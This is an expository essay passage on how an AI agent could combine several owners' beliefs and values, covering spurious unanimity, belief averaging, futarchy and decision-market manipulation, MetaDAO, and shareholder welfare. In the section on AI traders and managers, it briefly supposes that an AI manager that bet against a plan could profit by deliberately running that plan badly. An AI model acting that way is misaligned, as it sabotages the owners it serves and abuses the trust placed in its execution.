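Suppose the agent gives the owners equal weight, so it scores Paris and Rome at 10 each. It could toss a coin between them, which is worth 5 to each owner. Or it could promise to choose Paris if demand turns out high and Rome if it turns out low. Alice gives high demand a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives low demand a probability of 0.7, so this promise is worth 7 to each of them. Both owners prefer the promise to the coin toss, but the agent is indifferent because both cities have the same score, so it fails to respect their shared preference.

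To respect every such agreement, the agent would have to give more weight to Alice's wishes when demand is high and to Bob's when it is low. Critch and Russell's agent does roughly this when it settles bets between its principals. An agent with a single utility function can't do this, because it has to rank the cities the same way regardless of demand. Giving the owners fixed, unequal weights doesn't solve the problem either, unless one of them gets no weight.

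Mongin also considered letting the group value the same outcome differently in different states. A weighted sum then works again, but there is no longer a unique way to separate the group's probabilities from its values. As he puts it, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". When he added enough structure to identify the probabilities again, versions of the impossibility result returned.

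### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob agree on the promise about Paris and Rome only because each expects to win a bet against the other. People can also reach such agreements without meaning to bet. Suppose their firm can launch a product that will either raise or lower automation in its customers' factories. Alice wants more automation, so she scores "raise" at +10 and "lower" at −10. Bob wants less, so his scores are the reverse. Both score not launching at 0.

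Alice thinks the product will raise automation with a probability of 0.9, so she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from a launch. Bob thinks the probability is only 0.1, so he expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 as well. Both tell the agent to go ahead. Yet if they shared a belief, whatever it was, one owner's gain would be the other's loss:

| Shared probability that the product raises automation | Value of the launch to Alice | Value of the launch to Bob |
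|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +8 | −8 |
| 0.7 | +4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −8 | +8 |

Owners can agree on a plan for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997. His example is a bridge to a richer neighboring country. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to leave that way of life alone. Mongin argues that their agreement doesn't give an outside planner a reason to build the bridge, though it doesn't give the planner a reason to refuse either.

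Owners can agree on a voting rule in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a two-thirds rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

Spurious unanimity can even favor a plan that everyone would reject under most shared beliefs. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes two people who choose between a safe plan and a risky one. The safe plan is worth 0.9 to the first person and 0.8 to the second. The risky plan is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Each person assigns probability 0.9 to the state that favors them, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.9 for both. The first person is indifferent between the plans, and the second prefers the risky one. But if they agreed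 on any probability between 0.2 and 0.9 for the state that favors the first person, both would prefer the safe plan.

Mongin points out that the impossibility proofs depend on spurious agreements. They apply the rule about agreement to both a genuine agreement and a spurious one, and the two together rule out any compromise. This suggests weakening the rule so that it no longer covers spurious agreements.

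### Averaging beliefs and values separately

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) combined beliefs and values by requiring the group to follow its members' unanimous preference between plans only when all members agree on the probabilities of the plans' possible results. They proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

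The second part is surprising because the requirement covers only events on which the members already agree. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely, so each is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group has to be indifferent too, so it must also think the event is 50% likely. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the only probabilities that always meet this condition are weighted averages. Without further conditions, some weights can be zero or negative.

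With equal weights, the agent gives "raise" a probability of 0.5 and scores both results of the launch at 0. The rule's drawback is that even a small cost would make the agent refuse to launch, although each owner expects a gain of 8. The rule chooses Expand over Steady, as the Drèze average did, but it keeps beliefs separate from values.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate their case with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores a win at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. If they had similar beliefs, they would not fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should forbid it.

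### When news arrives

Averages of beliefs cause trouble when people learn something new. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a version of the duel in which the second man doesn't mind dying. At first the men have these beliefs:

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
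| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Then both learn that their weapons are equally good. If the group averages their beliefs and then updates, the probability that the first man is stronger rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If each man updates his own beliefs and the group then averages them, the probability is 0.72. The averaged utilities are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second wins, so the duel is worth about 0.08 by the first method and −0.19 by the second. The group therefore chooses the duel if it averages before updating and rejects it if it averages afterward.

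An AI agent that polled its owners once and then updated their average could therefore choose a different plan from an agent that polled them again after every piece of news. Owners who noticed this might delay or speed up news to get the plan they wanted.

Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only one kind of rule avoids the problem. It adds up utilities as before, but combines beliefs with a geometric average:

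group probability of state s = k × p₁(s)^v₁ × p₂(s)^v₂

Here p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the owners' probabilities, v₁ and v₂ are weights that add up to 1, and k makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. In the duel, this rule gives the first man a 0.80 chance of being stronger, whether the men update before or after they combine their beliefs.

The rule has drawbacks of its own. If an owner whose belief has any weight gives a state a probability of zero, the group's probability for that state is also zero. The group's probabilities also depend on how the agent divides the future into states. Suppose one owner gives low demand a probability of 0.1, the other gives it 0.5, and their beliefs have equal weight. The group's probability of high demand is then 0.75. Suppose the agent then splits low demand into "weak" and "very weak", and the first owner gives them 0.05 each while the second gives them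 0.4 and 0.1. The group's probability of high demand rises to 0.76, although neither owner has changed their mind about it.

Dietrich's rule also respects fewer agreements than the 2004 rule, because it guarantees them only when the owners share all their beliefs. He set this condition to exclude agreements that rest on a belief the owners share for conflicting reasons. For example, two people may both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because she thinks the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, and the other because he thinks they denied it and were wrong.

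### Forecasts that agree and are wrong

Any average of beliefs can mislead if the owners have separate, unshared information. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many balls, say 2% white and the rest black. Two people each draw a ball in secret, look at it and put it back. The agent asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even.

Suppose both drew white. Each reasons that the number of white balls drawn is even only if the other also drew white, so each reports a 2% probability that it is even. Any average of the two reports is also 2%. But an agent that understands the setup can infer from the two reports that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

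*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same kind of problem, called "complementary ignorance", against the 2004 rule. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's reports, because each then realizes that the other drew white. An agent should therefore show its owners one another's forecasts and let them revise their own before it averages anything.

### Two tests that need no single belief

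In 2014 two groups of economists proposed ways to judge a plan without choosing one set of probabilities. A plan meets the *no-betting criterion* of Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler if every owner it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one belief that would make all of them prefer it if they shared it.

Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a *belief-neutral* test, which a plan passes if it is better under every reasonable belief. They count any weighted average of the owners' beliefs as reasonable. In one version, a plan is better under a given belief if the sum of the owners' expected utilities is higher.

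The table shows the results of both tests for plans that Alice and Bob each prefer given their own beliefs. The launch now costs each owner 1, so each expects a net gain of 7.

| Plan | No-betting criterion | Belief-neutral test |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the product, instead of not launching | Fails | Worse |
| Expand with a payment of 20 from Alice to Bob, instead of Steady | Passes | No verdict |
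| Expand instead of Steady, when the owners can trade claims on both states | Passes | Better |

The launch fails the no-betting criterion because no shared belief would make both owners gain. It also fails the belief-neutral test because the owners lose a combined 2 under every belief.

Expand with a side payment passes the no-betting criterion because both owners would gain if they shared Alice's belief. She would get 50 and Bob 90, compared with 40 each under Steady. But Expand brings in more than Steady if Alice's probability is right and less if Bob's is right, so the belief-neutral test can't rank the two plans. With trade, the owners together receive more under Expand in either state, so both tests favor it.

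The no-betting criterion blocks pure bets, but it can approve a plan that makes sense under only one owner's belief. It also can't help when the owners want different plans. The belief-neutral test is stricter and can compare plans that the owners disagree about, but it often gives no answer. One owner with extreme beliefs can widen the range of beliefs so much that few plans pass. The owners would have to tell the agent what to do in such cases, perhaps to keep the current plan.

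Other theorists let each member hold a range of probabilities instead of a single set. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second rule to the usual one about agreement: the group may rank one plan at least as high as another only if some member does. The usual rule tends to narrow the group's range of beliefs, and the second tends to widen it. A group that obeys both rules can respect everyone's preferences only when all the members share a single set of probabilities. If they share a range instead, one member must dictate both the group's beliefs and its values.

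### Owners who want to act on their own beliefs

An agent that refuses a launch both its owners have asked for may seem high-handed, since they own the firm, know that they disagree, and are each willing to take the risk. Wolfelsperger defended the economists' rule about agreement by appealing to philosophical liberalism, but Mongin (2008) criticized that defense in *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être*.

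Mongin's 1997 argument is compatible with the owners' right to decide. He distinguishes the claim that a planner should endorse whatever everyone prefers from the democratic principle that people may decide matters for themselves. Spurious unanimity undermines the first claim. He thinks it also creates a problem for the democratic principle, but not one serious enough to call that principle into question.

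If Alice and Bob order the launch after hearing each other's reasons, an AI agent can carry it out because they have the right to decide. If they have only answered a poll separately, without discussing the launch, their answers are weak evidence that it is good for them, and the agent should tell Alice and Bob that they expect opposite results. Their right to decide is a weaker justification for the launch when other people would bear the losses.

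A more radical objection is that nobody can reliably tell which agreements are spurious. Suppose an owner thinks high and low demand are equally likely, but a unit of money is worth twice as much to her when demand is high. She will make the same choices as an owner who values money equally in both cases and gives high demand a probability of two-thirds. Dietrich says some theorists respond by giving up the idea of spurious unanimity and respecting all agreements, and cites work by Yves Sprumont as an example. An agent could ask its owners for their reasons as well as watching their choices, but it would then have to trust their answers.

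### Who chooses the weights

Harsanyi's theorem shows that the group's utility is a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights. The agent can't find them in the owners' preferences either, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If Alice scored the two results of the launch at +100 and −100 instead of +10 and −10, she would make the same choices. But an agent that added up the scores would give her ten times as much influence.

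The numbers describe which gambles a person would accept, so they also don't measure how much an outcome matters to that person. Carol's square-root utility shows that she dislikes risk, but it can't show whether 100 euros would do more for her than for Bob. Amartya Sen and others therefore disputed Harsanyi's claim that his sum represents the total well-being that utilitarians want to maximize.

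One solution is to rescale every owner's utility so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, then add the results with equal weights. Brandl proved that this rule, together with a simple average of beliefs, is the only one that satisfies his six conditions, one of which is that the rule treats everyone alike.

Rescaling makes the result depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose Alice scores "launch" at 10 and "wait" at 0, while Bob scores them at 0 and 8. After rescaling, each owner gives 1 to their favorite and 0 to the other, so the plans tie. Adding "close the firm", which Alice scores at −30 and Bob at 0, raises Alice's rescaled score for waiting to 0.75, because her scale now runs from −30 to 10. Waiting then beats launching by 1.75 to 1, although nobody has proposed closing the firm. An agent that draws up the list of outcomes can therefore change the decision.

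Harsanyi also suggested imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. This gives each member equal weight, but the observer still has to compare what it is like to be Alice with what it is like to be Bob. Mongin and Pivato add that if observers may choose their own probabilities of being each person, they will arrive at different weights. In a firm, people could also disagree about whether the observer should have an equal chance of being each owner or of holding each share. If Alice owned 80% of the firm and Bob owned the rest, her weight would be a half in the first case and four-fifths in the second.

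Beliefs also need weights, which can differ from the weights on values. Brandl's rules give each person one weight for beliefs and another for utility, before he adds the condition that everyone counts equally. Owners could therefore give more weight to an experienced forecaster's beliefs about demand without giving that person more say over the firm's purpose, though they would still have to agree on who the good forecasters are.

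### Values from the owners, facts from elsewhere

The agent doesn't have to take its probabilities from the owners. Mongin describes an "ex post" school of welfare economists, including Peter Hammond, who build the group's utility function from its members' utilities but don't require the group's probabilities to follow the members' probabilities. They think the planner should use all relevant information, which may include the members' beliefs.

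Critics of this school reply that every outcome has further consequences, and that people score an outcome partly by what they expect it to cause. Alice may score "more automation" at +10 because she expects it to raise wages, and Bob may score it at −10 because he expects it to lower them. Their utilities seem to express only values, but they also reflect a disagreement about facts. The owners can reduce the problem by scoring results closer to what they ultimately care about, such as wages, but the agent then has to forecast more.

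The agent would need only a probability of high demand to choose between Expand and Steady, but the ex post school doesn't specify how to find it.

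## Letting betting markets settle the facts, from 2000

One way to get that probability is to let people bet on it. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson began circulating a plan for a form of government he called *futarchy*. In *Futarchy*, he explains that voters would say what they want, and their representatives would turn it into a measure of national welfare. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise that measure, and a proposal would become law when the betting clearly indicated that it would do so. The journal version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), discusses thirty-three design issues.

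A firm's owners can divide the work in the same way, by voting on a measure of success and using a *decision market* to estimate that measure under each plan. The theorems about combining owners' beliefs don't rule this out, because the agent no longer bases its forecast on those beliefs.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose Alice and Bob's agent must choose between Expand and Steady:

1. Alice and Bob vote on a measure, say the firm's total payout at the end of the year.
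2. The agent opens a market for each plan. An Expand contract pays its holder the same amount as the firm pays out, so 200 or nothing, but it counts only if the firm adopts Expand. A Steady contract works the same way.
3. Anyone can trade, including the owners. The prices settle at 100 for Expand and 80 for Steady.
4. At a time it has announced, the agent compares the prices and adopts Expand.
5. The agent cancels every trade in Steady contracts and returns the money. At the end of the year it settles the Expand contracts.

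A trader who gives high demand a probability of 0.6 values an Expand contract at 120, so she expects to gain by buying it at 100. If the agent chooses Steady, she gets her 100 back. Without the refund, she would lose the 100, and her bid would depend on her guess about the agent's choice as well as on what Expand would earn.

Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build such bets from simpler claims. In the firm's case, a trader exchanges 1 for two tickets, "1 if Expand" and "1 if Steady". Exactly one of them will pay, so the pair is always worth 1. She can then bet on both plans with one deposit, buying Expand contracts with her Expand tickets and Steady contracts with her Steady tickets. If the agent chooses Expand, everything in the Steady market becomes worthless, but she keeps her Expand holdings.

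A price of 100 implies a 0.5 probability of high demand, which neither owner believes. The market lets Bob bet on his own view. He expects Expand to leave him 10 worse off than Steady, but he thinks an Expand contract is worth only 60. If he sells a quarter of a contract at 100, he expects to gain 0.25 × 40 = 10, which offsets this loss.

Hanson argues for trusting the prices because speculative markets have a good record. Racetrack odds beat racetrack experts, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts did. But none of those markets was used to choose between plans.

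### What a choice reveals

To choose well, the agent needs to know what each plan would cause. A conditional price estimates how the firm will do in the cases where it adopts the plan. That estimate can differ from the plan's effect if the choice itself reveals other information about the firm's prospects.

Suppose the agent treats the market as advice and also looks at a confidential order book. The firm will earn 120 if orders are strong and 40 if they are weak, and the two are equally likely. New office furniture costs 5 and earns nothing. Traders expect the agent to buy it in 90% of the strong cases and 10% of the weak ones. The price conditional on buying is then 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40 − 5 = 107, and the price conditional on not buying is 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 40 = 48. Because the prices differ by 59, buying the furniture seems to raise earnings by that amount, although it actually lowers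 them by 5.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares such prices to statistics on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer and thinner, so the statistics don't show that taking vitamin D pills lowers the risk of death.

Letting the prices make the decision removes the agent's secrets from the problem, but other news can still distort the prices. Suppose every trader gives high demand a probability of 0.3, so Expand is worth 60 and Steady 80. A survey will soon reveal demand. The agent may have to decide at any moment, and the decision and the survey are equally likely to come first. A trader who buys an Expand contract at price p can expect the following:

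| What happens | Chance | What the buyer gets, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The decision comes first, and Expand has the higher price | 0.50 | 60 |
| The survey comes first and shows high demand, so the agent expands | 0.15 | 200 |
| The survey comes first and shows low demand, so the agent chooses Steady | 0.35 | p, as a refund |

The contract is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.35p, which equals its price p when p is about 92, so Expand trades above Steady's 80. If the decision comes first, the agent adopts Expand, even though every trader considers it the worse plan. The refund causes this error because it protects buyers in many of the cases where Expand would have failed.

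Dynomight's example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels bets on the other. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's report of a real market that Bolton Bailey ran this way. Everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads, yet traders pushed B's price far above A's. A day before the market closed, they learned which side B always lands on, so the final prices were sound, but Dynomight then described a version with random timing in which the final prices would be unsound.

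Hanson accepts both cases and attributes them to timing, because news arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. If Alice and Bob's agent announces that it will decide at noon, before the survey can appear, Expand's price falls to 60 and Steady wins. If the agent doesn't know when it will want to decide, Hanson would add "wait" to the list of options. If the survey is certain to appear and waiting doesn't reduce the payoffs, waiting is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 80 = 116, and the agent would be right to wait.

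In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests opening the market to people who know what the decision-maker knows. He would reject about 5% of winning proposals at random, so that a rejection no longer implies bad news. He thinks serious distortions are rare.

Dynomight is less hopeful, and proves that no schedule of payouts fixes the problem if bets are void whenever the final price is below some cutoff. The payouts then contain no information about the void cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price, even if one thinks the plan is much better overall. Dynomight would still run such markets, but would treat their prices as skeptically as any other observational statistics.

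Hanson's remedies seem adequate when a decision is scheduled and the agent has no private information about it. But an AI agent that reads every email and invoice in the firm will usually have such information. It could publish what it knows before trading starts, but the firm's competitors would read it too.

People can also create the distortion on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a hypothetical $600,000 marketing campaign with a 20% chance of a valuable partnership. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so on average it loses $280,000. If news of the partnership will arrive while the market is open, traders price the campaign higher because they know it is most likely to pass when the news is good.

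### Trading to change the decision

A trader may also gain by misleading the market, even if she doesn't care which plan wins. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's estimates are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

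If she raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so she earns nothing. But if she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. She then expects a reward for correcting A's price and loses nothing on her false bets on B, because the manager cancels them. Another trader could profit by pushing B's price back up, so the trick works best just before the market closes.

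According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this incentive exists only if some of the markets become void and prices affect which ones. Futarchy has both features by design. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no *scoring rule* (a formula that pays people according to their forecasts and the outcome) can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader in a decision market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) takes this proof as a sign that using markets to make real decisions is hard.

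Chen and colleagues found a repair. The decision-maker gives every option some chance and draws one at random, with better odds for the options that the market prefers. It then divides each trader's reward by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose a trader's forecasts would earn s₁ on option 1 and s₂ on option 2 in ordinary markets, and the options have chances d₁ and d₂. Her expected reward is

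d₁ × (s₁ / d₁) + d₂ × (s₂ / d₂) = s₁ + s₂

The chances cancel out, so she gains nothing by changing them. Chen and colleagues also proved that no reward formula can guarantee honest forecasts if any option might have no chance of being chosen.

The repair has two costs. The agent must sometimes adopt a plan that the market considers worse, and somebody must fund very large rewards when it does. With Expand at 100 and Steady at 80, the costs are:

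| Chance that the agent adopts Steady | Average loss from doing so | Rewards on Steady, if the draw picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10 times normal |
| 5% | 1 | 20 times normal |
| 1% | 0.2 | 100 times normal |

Lowering the chance of randomly choosing a worse action raises the largest possible payout to traders, which grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) calls having to choose worse actions an inefficiency and looks for a way to avoid it. Few owners would let a random draw settle an irreversible decision, such as selling the firm. The draw also has to be binding, because traders regain the incentive to manipulate the market if they think the agent will ignore an unwelcome result.

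Even then, the guarantee covers only single forecasts by traders who care about their average winnings. Someone who trades repeatedly might mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later. In the journal version, Chen, Kash and Ruberry consider asking a single expert to recommend an action, which can work without random choices. For example, a consultant who receives 1% of the firm's payout has a reason to recommend the plan they expect to pay most, but the firm then misses out on what everyone else knows.

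### Traders who want a particular plan

Chen's traders have no stake in the decision, but owners, staff and suppliers do. Bob might sell Expand contracts until their price falls below 80. If he succeeds, the agent adopts Steady and cancels his trades, so the attempt costs him nothing. If he fails, he has sold contracts for more than he thinks they are worth. Alice would buy from him because she wants Expand adopted and thinks the contracts are worth more than he does. If few other people trade, the price will depend on which of the two has more money to bet.

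Outsiders may have even more to gain. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers an organization that compares two prices for its token (a tradable digital share), one if a proposal passes and one if it fails. The proposal passes if the first price is at least 2% higher. Someone asks for $1 million for consulting that the organization doesn't need, so the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed.

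To win, the proposer must hold the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who sells, overpaying by $0.04 per token. If skeptics sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on these trades to collect $1 million. Skeptics would have to sell 25 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable. If the proposal fails, the system cancels the proposer's trades.

Skeptics are less willing to bet against vague proposals. In another of the post's examples, a skeptic thinks a proposal with secret terms is 60% likely to be bad. Betting against it would earn her $26,000 if it turned out to be bad, but lose her $60,000 if it turned out to be good. On average she would lose 0.4 × 60,000 − 0.6 × 26,000 = $8,400, so she doesn't bet.

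A threat can make a harmful proposal pass even when prices are accurate. Suppose a supplier asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its support if refused. The "pass" price falls to $0.99, but the threat lowers the "fail" price to $0.965, so the proposal passes. An organization known for refusing threats would receive fewer of them, but an agent that always picks the option with the higher price can't build that reputation.

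The post concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals, even though they could then approve their own and block other people's. One reader replied that traders would heavily punish even small extractions, because they would expect more to follow. If so, the attacks would cost more than the examples suggest.

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse policies when nobody was manipulating the market. An AI agent that must follow the price wouldn't underuse it out of suspicion, but it also couldn't ignore a rigged price.

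### What the measure leaves out

Even with perfect forecasts, the agent can choose a bad plan if the owners vote for the wrong measure. Suppose it could skip this year's maintenance, which would raise the payout from Steady's 80 to a guaranteed 110 but lead to repairs costing 60 next year. The market would correctly price this plan at 110, above Expand's 100, so an agent told to maximize this year's payout would adopt it.

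Owners can put more of their values into the measure. If they dislike risk as Carol does, they could vote for the square root of the payout. Steady would then score about 8.9 and Expand, at even odds, about 7.1, so the agent would choose Steady. Hanson suggests that a nation might start with GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. But each addition needs a weight, and a vote on several weights can cycle, as a vote on plans can.

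*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few parties might choose the values built into a market, even if the members approve the market in a routine vote.

### MetaDAO

The main test of futarchy has come from cryptocurrency projects. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that shares a pool of money and makes decisions through software on a blockchain. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* describes MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, as the first practical application of futarchy. Organizations have put at least 96 proposals to MetaDAO's markets since November 2023.

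Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that spends too much on rewards for its users. Someone proposes to cut them by 70%. MetaDAO opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and traders deposit money or tokens to trade in them. The proposal passes if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* explains that the recorded price can move only a limited amount each minute, usually 1–5% of the current price. A last-minute burst of buying therefore has little effect.

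The owners never vote on a measure of success. Alea Research notes that the system implements only the half of Hanson's idea about beliefs, since traders always judge proposals by the token's price. Using the price lets bets settle quickly, because a winning "pass" token becomes an ordinary token. But it also means that the objective can reward whatever excites buyers, as a share price can.

Trading started small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million of trades after a new version of the system appeared in May 2024. Sanctum, one of the projects using it, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though some may have joined because they expected rewards.

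According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth. The number of organizations that had launched on MetaDAO rose from two to eight, and their tokens had a total market value of $219 million. The quarter's trading on proposals was therefore less than 2% of that value. To make trading easier, MetaDAO now lends part of each organization's ordinary trading pool to its decision markets. In October 2025, MetaDAO's own decision market approved a sale of up to two million tokens, which raised $10 million.

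A year later, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. Galaxy's *Why Futarchy Matters* also mentions that Optimism, another blockchain project, has experimented with using futarchy to allocate grants.

Market decisions aren't always final. Blockworks summarizes a filing in which futarchy governs all of MetaDAO's decisions, but any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals. Some well-known projects also keep ordinary voting. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model* names Jito and Drift, and quotes MetaDAO's founder on how hard people find the system to learn.

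There is little evidence on whether the markets choose well. Token prices rose after several launches, but nobody knows what would have happened under the rejected options. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) comes closest, using data and simulations to explore whether DAOs that fund research could tie decisions to goals their members had chosen. A direct test would instead have to settle some real decisions at random and compare the results. Evidence on manipulation is also thin. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes attacks that the rules allow, but they are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence of how often manipulation happens.

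### AI traders and AI managers

AI agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each run by a language model, that traded twelve cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. Those were ordinary markets, and there is no good public evidence yet that AI agents do much of the trading in decision markets or that any AI manager follows the results of one.

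AI traders could increase trading in thin markets, since they can study decisions too small to be worth a person's time. But if many of them ran on the same model, they might share the same mistakes, and heavy trading would make the market look better informed than it was.

An AI manager that can trade raises a harder problem. Hanson wants decision-makers to trade so that prices include what they know, but Dynomight mentions the worry that a company's chair could bet on a decision and then make whichever choice wins the bet. Requiring the AI manager to follow the market price would prevent this, but the manager would still carry out the plan. If it had bet against Expand, it could profit by running Expand badly.

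## Owners who care about more than money, 2017 to 2026

Betting markets can estimate what a plan will earn, but some owners also care about what it does to other people. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a firm's goal can leave such concerns out. In his view, executives work for the owners and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Executives who give up profit to reduce pollution beyond what the law requires are in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Owners who care about pollution can spend their own money on it. The argument resembles Fisher's separation theorem, except that it concerns owners' morals rather than their patience.

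Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that a firm should follow its owners' wishes, but deny that those wishes are only about money. If a consumer would spend $100 to reduce pollution by $120, they ask, why wouldn't she want a company she owns to do the same? Friedman's separation works for charity, because shareholders can give away their dividends as easily as a firm can give away its profit. It fails when the same activity produces the profit and the harm, and owners can't undo the harm cheaply. For example, Walmart sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Its shareholders could have spent their dividends on gun control, but ending the sales might have been more effective.

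Hart and Zingales therefore want firms to maximize *shareholder welfare* instead of market value. Shareholder welfare includes the owners' moral and social concerns, which Friedman would leave to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales reply that politics often works badly, and that it is hard to write a regulation that makes companies treat workers with dignity.

### Alice and Bob with a polluted river

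Suppose Expand pollutes a river. Alice doesn't mind, but Bob counts the harm as a loss of 20. They can still buy or sell claims on high and low demand at 0.5 each, so each expects 70 in money from Expand and 56 from Steady. After subtracting the harm, Expand is worth only 50 to Bob, so he prefers Steady. He can use the market to bet on low demand, but trading doesn't reduce the pollution.

Friedman's advice would still work if Bob could clean the river cheaply. His half of the firm is worth 50 today under Expand and 40 under Steady. If the cleanup costs him 5, he has 45 left, which buys 90 low-demand payments, so he expects 0.7 × 90 = 63. He would then support Expand, as Alice does. But if the cleanup costs him more than 10, he would prefer Steady.

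Now suppose that cleaning the river would cost Bob 30, but the firm could prevent the pollution by installing a filter for 10.

| Plan | Market value | Value to Alice | Value to Bob, counting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Expand | 100 | 70 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Expand with a filter | 90 | 63 | 63 |

An agent that maximizes market value would choose Expand without the filter. The filter would cost Alice 7 and benefit Bob by 13, so he could pay her to accept it. But in a firm with thousands of owners, each might wait for someone else to pay.

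### What a prosocial owner votes for

A *prosocial* owner cares about what the firm does to others as well as about the money it pays. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders choose between a clean plan and a dirty one. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean plan if

profit from clean > profit from dirty − λ × damage

Suppose the dirty plan earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean plan earns $100 and does none. The clean plan is better for society, by $100 to $90 after subtracting the damage. But a shareholder votes for it only if λ is above 5/6. If the damage were less than the $50 difference in profit, every shareholder would vote for the dirty plan.

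In the model, people feel responsible only for harm they help to choose. An investor may therefore vote against a dirty plan yet pay full price for shares in a firm that has already adopted one. Hart and Zingales make this assumption because many people who care about others still own shares in tobacco or gun companies. The assumption also affects what happens when someone tries to buy the firm.

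### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales argue that unrestricted takeovers push firms toward pursuing only profit, even when most shareholders would vote against it. They call this *amoral drift*.

Suppose the firm has many small shareholders and follows the clean plan, so it is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the firm at $120. The bidder also announces that, after winning a majority, they will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values it at $110.

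| A shareholder's choice | Value of the firm to that shareholder if the bid succeeds | Value if the bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to the bidder | $120 | $120, with the option of buying back at $100 |
| Refuse | $110 | $100 |

Selling pays more in both cases. Each shareholder also knows that their small holding is very unlikely to decide the outcome, so even prosocial shareholders hardly feel responsible for it. They all sell, and the bidder pays $120 for a firm that will be worth $150 under the dirty plan. A prosocial bidder can't profit from doing the reverse, because turning a $150 dirty firm into a $100 clean one loses $50.

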